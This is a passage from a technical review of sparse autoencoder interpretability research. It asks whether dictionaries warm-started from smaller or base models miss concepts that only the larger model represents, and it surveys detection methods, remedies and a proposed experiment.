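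This result weakens the comparisons in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models* and *Gemma Scope*, because both teams trained the chat models' own SAEs on web-style documents. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum and colleagues only added chat markers around each document. If those SAEs also lacked a latent for refusal, a base model's SAE could match them without containing any concept new to the chat model. A test of warm starts could fail in the same way. If a concept that only the larger model represents is rare in the training text, the dictionary trained from scratch may miss it too, and the warm start would look harmless.

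The arrangement of the text can also matter. *Breaking the Block* (2026) proposes a training method for instruction-tuned models that keeps the data continuous. On Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the resulting features counted as high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for two baseline methods.

### Diffusion models and pruned models

Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base and instruction-tuned versions of one such model, Dream-7B. At five layers from 1 to 23, the two SAEs behaved almost identically on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest one tested, the base SAE raised the loss much more than the instruction-tuned SAE did, including on responses that the tuned model wrote.

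*DLM-Scope* concludes that the base model's dictionary fails to capture directions needed for following instructions at that depth. This is the most direct sign of missing concepts in these transfer tests, but the paper did not search for the concepts. Dictionaries may also be hard to reuse in the deepest layers for other reasons. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) found that the last layer of Pythia models had a distinctive pattern of reconstruction errors and needed its own SAE, although no fine-tuning was involved.

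Loss is also an odd measure for Dream-7B, because inserting an SAE at an early layer can lower it.

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned half the weights in the main parts of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, then applied SAEs made for the original models. The table shows explained variance at layer 12 of the pruned Gemma model.

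| Activations | Original model's SAE | SAE trained on the pruned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| MLP output | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Residual stream | 0.87 | 0.88 |

Training an SAE from scratch on the target model doesn't always give the better dictionary. In the residual stream, the original SAE raised the loss by 0.11, compared with 0.17 for the newly trained one. The average share absorbed was also lower for the original SAE (0.11 versus 0.36), but full absorption was rarer in the new one.

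But reusing a dictionary is easier when going from the original model to a pruned one, because a model with half its weights removed probably has few concepts that the original lacked, much as a smaller model probably has few that a larger one lacks. Gupte and colleagues also tested only for known concepts, such as the country a city is in.

### Training the old dictionary further

Kissane and colleagues also trained Mistral's base SAE further on 5 million tokens of activations from the chat model, compared with 800 million tokens for the chat SAE trained from scratch. As the first table shows, this raised explained variance on all tokens from 0.32 to 0.65, close to the 0.69 of the SAE trained from scratch. The warm-started SAE was also slightly sparser, with an average of 86 active latents compared with 101.

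Much of this improvement came from the outliers. Without them, the base SAE already had an explained variance of 0.61 before any further training. The experiment was meant to fix the outliers, and it did, but fixing them doesn't require learning new concepts.

Rare concepts have little chance of being learned in such a short run. A concept that appears on one token in 100,000 would come up about 50 times in 5 million tokens, compared with 8,000 times in 800 million. The extra training also used web text, where concepts specific to chat models would be rarer still. Kissane and colleagues did not compare how interpretable the two SAEs' latents were, and they left to future work the question of how many latents were new, changed or gone.

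Nobody checked which concepts the new dictionary lacked, so this result has the same gap as Chen and colleagues' test of warm starts across model sizes.

### Do latents change as a model learns?

Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, provide a better test because later ones represent concepts that earlier ones don't. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on successive checkpoints. They started the first SAE from random weights and each later one from the SAE for the previous checkpoint. The later SAEs needed less than a twentieth as many training steps as the first.

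The method relies on neighbouring checkpoints having similar activations. Xu and colleagues prove that a single training step changes activations only slightly if gradients are bounded, the learning rate is small enough and activations depend smoothly on the weights. They note that real training may not meet these conditions exactly.

Their main example is layer 4 of Pythia-410M, starting before training, when some latents already responded to single tokens and many others looked like noise. The researchers followed 256 latents by their position in the dictionary. Some kept responding to the same token, while others shifted to a different token or a broader concept. Latents that began as noise gradually came to respond to one token or theme. For instance, a latent for user authentication might respond to both "authentication" and "getRole()".

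To measure how gradually this happened, they took the 25 tokens in context that most strongly activated each latent at the final checkpoint. They then went back through the earlier checkpoints and compared the model's activations at those same places:

$$M_i(t)=\overline{\text{sim}}\big(A_i^t\big)-\overline{\text{sim}}\big(A_{\text{random}}\big)$$

The first term is the average similarity between the 25 activations for latent i at checkpoint t, and the second is the same average for unrelated activations. The score was high from the start for latents tied to single tokens, but usually rose gradually for broader concepts. The directions kept changing after a latent's meaning had settled, and became stable only late in training.

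This is the best evidence so far that a warm-started dictionary can learn concepts its source never had. Many latents changed what they responded to despite the anchoring. Xu and colleagues also compared the chain with SAEs trained in the usual way, and report that the two behaved similarly and that the convergence was not an artefact of the method.

One limit on what this implies for a warm start from a smaller model is the amount of training. Suppose a chain ran through every Pythia-410M checkpoint, and each SAE after the first received a full twentieth of a normal run. By the last checkpoint, number 153, the dictionary would have had almost nine full runs of training. Chen and colleagues' warm start, by contrast, saves compute by stopping early.

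Xu and colleagues also followed latents rather than concepts. They chose the 25 places for each score by looking at latents in the final dictionary, so a concept that never got a latent would not appear in the analysis.

### Neighbouring layers

Neighbouring layers have similar activations because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Ghilardi and colleagues cite their own earlier work showing that SAEs can transfer to both earlier and later layers of the same model. Reconstruction got worse as the angle between the layers' activations grew.

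*Group-SAE* trains a single SAE on several similar layers at once instead of moving one from layer to layer. For three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, this cut training compute by up to 50%, but reconstruction was slightly worse. Running the language model to collect activations takes as much compute as before, so the method saves most when training the SAEs takes more compute than collecting activations.

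A shared SAE trains on activations from every layer in its group from the beginning, so no layer gets a head start. But it could still miss concepts found at only one layer. Ghilardi and colleagues trained each SAE on 1 billion activations, whether it covered one layer or several. In a group of four layers, a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 at a single layer would therefore appear in only one training activation in 400,000. They rated a sample of 64 latents from each SAE and found them about as interpretable as those in ordinary SAEs, but such ratings can't reveal missing concepts.

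### Why a change of size is harder

In all these cases, the old and new activations have the same dimension, so reuse needs no stitch and no rank limit applies. An old latent can respond to any direction in the new activations, including one that represents a new concept.

Models need more than equal dimension to share a dictionary. Gemma 1 showed this, as did the five small transformers that needed a rotation first. Base and chat models usually avoid this problem because fine-tuning leaves most of the weights nearly unchanged, so a direction keeps roughly the same meaning. Models of different sizes share no weights, and a stitch only partly makes up for that. Excluding outliers, Mistral's base SAE left 32% of the variance unexplained on its own model and 39% on the chat model. Unexplained variance rose four times as much from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, by 28 percentage points.

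A single jump between model sizes also lacks the gradual steps of a chain of checkpoints. Each SAE in the chain has to adapt to only a small change, and a latent can track a concept while the model is still forming it. In a larger model that has finished training, a scale-only concept is already fully formed, so a latent has to learn it starting from the weights it learned on the smaller model.

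## How can missed concepts be detected and recovered?

A dictionary's usual score barely changes when no latent learns a concept that only the larger model represents. Detecting the omission requires testing for concepts directly, and showing that starting from a smaller model caused it requires a comparison with dictionaries trained from scratch.

### Why explained variance can't show a miss

Missing a concept that appears on one token in 100,000 changes explained variance only in the fifth decimal place, by the estimate at the start of the report. If the concept accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token, the change is about one millionth. A warm-started dictionary could lack thousands of such concepts and still explain more variance than one trained from scratch, if it reconstructed common concepts slightly better.

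A dictionary that lacks a concept scores about 0.1 lower on the tokens that contain it, which makes the miss easy to see. But this test requires knowing which concept to look for and having examples of it.

Korznikov and colleagues measured how much score and coverage can differ, using artificial activations built from known concepts. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the concepts and built each activation from about 20 of them. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with about 20 active at a time, so every concept could have had its own latent. They tested TopK, JumpReLU and two newer designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of activations, and Matryoshka arranges latents in nested groups.

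When all concepts were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, yet still explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 concepts at a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common concepts appeared in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about 3 in a million. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

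Dictionaries with the same score differed about fivefold in how many concepts they contained. The score also doesn't reflect most of what TopK missed. In data like this, the most frequent 43% of concepts account for nearly 99% of all concept occurrences, so adding the other 57% would hardly change the score.

One hundred dimensions is far fewer than a language model has, so these directions overlap more and are harder to recover. The percentages may not carry over to real models. But a larger space wouldn't make explained variance more sensitive to rare concepts.

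Other common scores have the same weakness. Korznikov and colleagues kept the decoder directions of some SAEs close to their random starting values. These SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones at detecting known concepts from a few latents (0.69 versus 0.72) and at making targeted edits to the model (0.73 versus 0.72).

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for missing concepts by name in three dictionaries for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on its last token. The model then wrote an explanation of each latent, and a person judged whether any explanation was specifically about the concept.

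Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the dictionary with 34 million latents.

They also looked at 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a latent depended closely on how often its name appeared in text like the training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of a latent when its frequency was slightly below

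$$p_{50}\approx\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The table applies this formula to their three dictionaries.

| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

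A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. The frequency measure is crude because a search for the metal "lead" also counts the verb. The SAEs' training text was also similar to the model's, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The rule fits the artificial test fairly well. A dictionary with 3,200 live latents should find concepts that appear at least once in 3,200 activations, which is about 54% of the concepts in that test. TopK found 43%. A shortage of latents could explain most of what TopK missed, but not why the other three designs missed so much more.

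If the rule also held for Chen and colleagues' dictionaries with 32,768 latents, a concept would need to appear about once in 33,000 tokens to have an even chance of being in the dictionary. One that appears once in 100,000 would probably be missing from both the warm-started dictionary and the one trained from scratch. Dead latents raise the required frequency. With 8,000 of them, it would be about once in 25,000 tokens.

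Researchers could also look for anchoring by plotting the share of concepts that have a latent against concept frequency, with separate curves for shared and scale-only concepts. If the two curves coincide in dictionaries trained from scratch but the scale-only curve is lower in warm-started ones, anchoring is a likely cause.

A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City, though an auditor looking for a single latent would still miss it.

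### Moving latents between dictionaries

Searching for concepts by name finds only the gaps that someone thought to check. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduces SAE stitching, which needs no list of concepts. It inserts latents from one dictionary into another dictionary for the same activations and measures whether reconstruction improves. Despite its name, the method involves no map between models.

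The arithmetic shows why this separates new information from old. Let r be the error that the receiving dictionary leaves on an activation. Insert a latent with value z and a decoder direction d of length one. Ignoring the bias terms, the squared error changes by

$$\|r-z\,d\|^2-\|r\|^2=z^2-2z\,(d\cdot r)$$

If the receiving dictionary already reconstructs everything along d, then d·r is zero and the error rises by z², because the dictionary now adds the same information twice. If it missed the latent's whole contribution, d·r equals z and the error falls by z². On average, the insertion reduces the error when more than half of the contribution was missing.

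The paper calls latents that improve reconstruction "novel". The rest are "reconstruction latents", which are often finer versions of latents the smaller dictionary already has. The researchers swap these in for their counterparts instead of adding them. Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by cosine similarity. On GPT-2 small, a latent counts as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller dictionary is below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary were novel relative to a dictionary with 768.

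One of the 657 latents activates on the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The table gives each dictionary's mean squared error on text where this latent is inactive and on text where it is active.

| Dictionary | Latent inactive | Latent active |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 latents | 2.23 | 2.52 |
| 768 latents | 2.70 | 3.29 |

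The larger dictionary is better everywhere, but its lead grows from 0.48 to 0.77 where "make sure" appears. The extra 0.29 is a sign that the smaller dictionary lacks some information.

Cosine similarity is a risky shortcut, though. The researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. It can also misclassify latents that combine simpler ones, such as their Einstein latent, which combines directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. An equal blend of three perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel under the 0.7 threshold even if the other dictionary already had all three. Inserting the latent into that dictionary and measuring the error would give the right answer.

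SAE stitching would suit warm starts because a warm-started dictionary and one trained from scratch both describe the larger model's activations. Researchers would need at least two dictionaries trained from scratch with different seeds. They could insert the first one's latents into the warm-started dictionary and, separately, into the second one. If 3,000 latents added information to the warm-started dictionary and 2,900 added information to the second, the warm start would have lost little more than a change of seed does. Inserting the warm-started dictionary's latents into one trained from scratch would show what training from scratch missed.

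When researchers insert a latent into a dictionary to test for a missed concept, they should average the error only over tokens where that latent is active. Otherwise, a rare latent will barely change the average. They would also have to check whether the smaller model represents each novel concept, since the dictionary can miss concepts that both models represent. No published study has done this for a warm-started dictionary.

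### Replacing duplicates

The same is true of the remedies. None has a published test on a small-to-large warm start, so the evidence comes from other settings.

Schnass developed a remedy for the spurious fixed points in which a dictionary learns one atom twice and blends two others into one. Many algorithms replace one of the copies with a random atom, but this works slowly. A random atom is nearly perpendicular to everything, so the algorithm seldom picks it.

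Her method takes the replacement from the errors instead. If the dictionary blends $a_2$ and $a_3$, the error on a signal containing just one of them is about half of $a_2-a_3$, up to sign. The algorithm learns a few candidate atoms from such errors while it trains the main dictionary, then replaces the duplicate with the best one. The dictionary now contains both $a_2+a_3$ and $a_2-a_3$. Any small imbalance between them grows over the next few rounds, until one atom points at $a_2$ and the other at $a_3$.

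Schnass tested this with 192 atoms in 128 dimensions and 20 random starts. After 100 rounds, the algorithm missed about 1% of the atoms without replacement and about 0.1% with random replacement. With her candidates, it found every atom within 55 rounds. This added little computation because the algorithm learned only five candidates at a time.

It might work even faster in an SAE. A latent along $a_2-a_3$ has a positive inner product with $a_2$ and a negative one with $a_3$, so with a ReLU it would activate only for the $a_2$ concept. Nobody seems to have tried this.

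Similar latents in a language model may represent different concepts. Deleting a latent for "lawsuit" because it resembles one for "trial" would create a miss. In Schnass's test, the true atoms were random and nearly perpendicular, so two similar learned atoms had to be copies. A strict threshold reduces the risk of deleting a distinct concept. In her test, replacing only atoms with a cosine above 0.9 still led to full recovery, although more slowly than with a threshold of 0.5.

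### Reviving dead latents

Resampling can free a stuck dictionary by giving a dead latent new weights that point towards whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly. In the example from Tang and colleagues, one latent is dead and the other reconstructs both concepts, (1, 0) and (0, 1), as (½, ½). Suppose the dead latent is pointed along the first concept's error, (1, −1)/√2, and both latents can be active. On (1, 0), the revived latent takes the value 0.71 and adds (½, −½), which makes the reconstruction perfect. It stays inactive on (0, 1). The total loss falls from 1 to ½, and the remaining error pulls the live latent towards the second concept.

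Tang and colleagues tried resampling dead latents on Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents and about 120 million activations. Resampling after 5,000 of the 30,000 training steps lowered the final loss. They report only the loss, so the experiment doesn't show whether the revived latents represented missing concepts.

The extra loss term that Chen and colleagues left out has a similar effect, but works continuously. In its usual form for TopK SAEs, it is

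$$L_{\text{aux}}=\tfrac{1}{32}\,\|r-\hat r\|^2$$

where r is the dictionary's error and $\hat r$ is an attempt to reconstruct that error with dead latents, usually the 512 with the largest values. Dead latents then get a gradient, for a modest amount of extra arithmetic. Gao and colleagues' results, described at the start of the report, show that this works at the scale of GPT-4.

Either method would let the dead latents in a warm-started dictionary represent new concepts. But both prioritise large errors, so among concepts that only larger models represent, they would help more with common ones than with rare ones.

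### Adding latents to the inherited ones

Researchers can make room for new concepts in a warm-started dictionary, even one without dead latents, by appending randomly initialized latents. Adding 4,096 latents to a dictionary of 32,768 increases training compute by about an eighth. To keep the dictionary the same size, they could instead replace the least active inherited latents with random ones.

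Random latents help most when a concept lies outside the inherited subspace, because no inherited latent responds to it at first. In 768 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random latents has a cosine of about 0.13 with any given direction. This weak response may be enough to provide a gradient.

If an inherited latent already overlaps with the concept at a cosine of 0.9, it responds about seven times as strongly as a new, randomly initialized latent. The random latent would rarely be among the 64 that a TopK dictionary keeps active, and might soon stop activating altogether. Pointing the new latents along the dictionary's largest errors, as Schnass does with her candidates, would make them more likely to be selected.

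A better starting point may not be enough in a large dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that starting a classical algorithm from an SAE's decoder gave it an advantage over a random start, but the advantage disappeared with 5,000 or more concepts because neither start led to a good dictionary.

### Training a second dictionary on the error

Another option is to leave the warm-started dictionary unchanged and train a small second one to reconstruct its errors. The second dictionary's latents can then represent only what the first fails to capture, and its training compute depends mainly on its size.

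Researchers have tried to find concepts missed by a general dictionary for Gemma 2B, using collections of school and college textbooks. When they trained the general dictionary further on a subject, its error fell, but its latents barely changed, and the same texts still activated them most. A small dictionary trained on the general dictionary's errors recovered slightly less of the language model's performance than further training did, but its latents were rarer in web text and less like the existing ones. In a blind comparison, human raters judged these latents more specific to the subject than those from a small dictionary trained directly on the textbooks.

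Each textbook collection had at most 10 million tokens, so longer training might have changed the inherited latents more. Still, the result is one of the clearest signs that a dictionary can improve its score on new material without learning new concepts.

The method works less well for concepts that overlap with old ones. For example, the slanted concept from the transfer section lies along (1, 0, 1)/√2. The inherited latent reconstructs the part along (1, 0, 0), which leaves only the part along (0, 0, 1) for the second dictionary to learn. Its new latent activates when the concept is present, which is what an auditor needs. But the new latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the true one, so steering with it would be less precise. The inherited latent also still activates on both the old concept and the new one.

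### Pooling several runs

If runs with different seeds find different rare concepts, combining their latents should cover more of those concepts. For example, if each run independently has a 50% chance of finding a concept, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five runs finds it. If each run has a 10% chance, that falls to 41%.

Those estimates are optimistic, because all runs favour frequent concepts and may miss the same rare ones. Five runs also take five times the compute of one, which cancels the reduction in compute that motivated the warm start. With the same compute, researchers could train one dictionary with five times as many latents. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, that dictionary would capture concepts about five times rarer, provided the extra latents kept activating and the training text contained enough examples.

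A pool also contains many duplicates. Song and colleagues found that when dictionaries from separate runs were closely matched, the explanations of their matched latents also tended to be similar, so looking for close matches is a reasonable way to find duplicates. But researchers shouldn't keep only the latents that appear in several runs, because pooling is meant to add concepts that appear in only one.

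The useful pool that takes the least compute might contain just two dictionaries, the warm-started one and one trained from scratch. SAE stitching could then identify which latents in the dictionary trained from scratch add new information.

### Fixing latents to known concepts

Tang and colleagues propose a remedy called feature anchoring, which has nothing to do with anchoring in the sense used here. It adds a penalty that pulls the first k latents towards known directions:

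$$L=L_{\text{SAE}}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(\|e_i-a_i\|^2+\|d_i-a_i\|^2\Big)$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are a latent's encoder and decoder directions, and $a_i$ is the known direction. The rest of the dictionary trains as usual. On real data, the researchers get each $a_i$ by averaging the activations of examples that share a label.

On their artificial benchmark with 1,000 concepts, they scored only the concepts they had not fixed. Recovery rose from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK, so fixing some latents helped the others a little.

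Tang and colleagues also report much larger gains that are harder to trust. With 800 concepts and 100 fixed directions, recovery for ReLU SAEs rose from 0 to 100%. But the average best match was only 0.44, so that test can't have applied the main benchmark's cosine threshold of 0.95.

They also fixed 30 latents in SAEs for CLIP, a model that represents images and text, to the average activations of labelled image classes. The share of classes that a TopK SAE matched rose from 0 to 24%. But they didn't subtract the overall average first, so the class averages may all resemble each other, and a latent fixed to one could match several.

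When warm-starting a dictionary, an auditor could fix one latent to the direction for giving in under pressure. That would guarantee a latent for the concept, but anyone who has the direction can already detect the concept without an SAE. The method would be more useful if fixing a few dozen known scale-only concepts helped the dictionary find unknown ones. The small gains on the artificial benchmark are only weak evidence that it does.

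### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test needs a pair of models and a set of concepts that only the larger one represents. Qwen 3B and 7B are a natural choice because a usable direction for giving in seems to appear between those sizes, but one concept isn't enough. If training from scratch finds 60% of such concepts and a warm start finds 40%, the gap would be nearly three standard errors with 100 concepts, but only about 1.4 with 25, which could easily be chance.

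To collect that many, researchers would train probes for several hundred candidate concepts on both models. A concept would qualify if its probe worked on new examples in the larger model but stayed near chance at every layer of the smaller one. Checking every layer matters because the smaller model might represent the concept at a different depth. They should set the threshold in advance and include control concepts that both models clearly represent, as Aamir and Bin Adil did, to show that the smaller model's failures don't come from a bad probe.

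The concepts also need a suitable frequency, because every dictionary will probably miss concepts much rarer than one token per live latent and find very common ones. Researchers can adjust the frequency by adding training texts that contain the concepts.

They would then train dictionaries from four kinds of start.

| Starting dictionary | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Random weights, with at least five seeds | How many concepts ordinary training finds, and how much this varies |
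| The smaller model's dictionary | Whether the warm start finds fewer |
| The smaller model's dictionary, with an eighth of its latents replaced by random ones | Whether some free latents are enough to fix the problem |
| A scrambled version of the smaller model's dictionary | Whether the inherited concepts themselves cause the misses |

Researchers could scramble the dictionary by applying one random rotation to all its encoder and decoder directions before transferring it. The latents would keep their lengths, the angles between them and the rank limit, but would no longer align with the smaller model's concepts. If the ordinary warm start missed more of the concepts that only the larger model represents than the scrambled one did, the inherited concepts would be the cause. If both missed the same number, the likelier cause would be the narrow subspace or the transferred weights.

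Every run should use the same number of latents, the same amount of text and the extra loss term for dead latents. Each warm start also needs several runs with different small dictionaries and text orders. Researchers should keep a copy of each dictionary at half the budget, roughly where Chen and colleagues' saving applies, and another at the end. If a gap at the halfway point closes by the end, it would have come from stopping early.

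To score a dictionary on a concept, researchers could pick the latent whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the concept, then test how well it detects the concept in new texts. Chen and colleagues choose latents for their probes by the same difference in average activation. Repeating the test with 50 latents would distinguish concepts that the dictionary spreads over many latents from those it lacks altogether.

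The researchers should also score shared concepts that match the scale-only ones in frequency and strength. Let s be the share of concepts found from scratch and w the share found from a warm start. The comparison that matters is

$$\Delta=(s_{\text{scale-only}}-w_{\text{scale-only}})-(s_{\text{shared}}-w_{\text{shared}})$$

A warm start that is only undertrained would find fewer concepts of both kinds, so Δ would stay near zero. If, instead, training from scratch finds 50% of each kind, while the warm start finds 40% of the scale-only concepts and 60% of the shared ones, Δ is 20 percentage points, as you'd expect if inherited concepts were taking the place of new ones. That interpretation also requires the first bracket to be positive, because Δ can rise just from the warm start finding more shared concepts.

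This wouldn't take much compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B in about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. Twenty such runs would take about ten days on a single GPU, though a 7B model would need more. A first version with artificial activations would need even less compute. Researchers could generate a few thousand known concepts, leave some out of the smaller model's activations, and run the whole transfer. They would then know exactly which concepts were scale-only, without training any probes.
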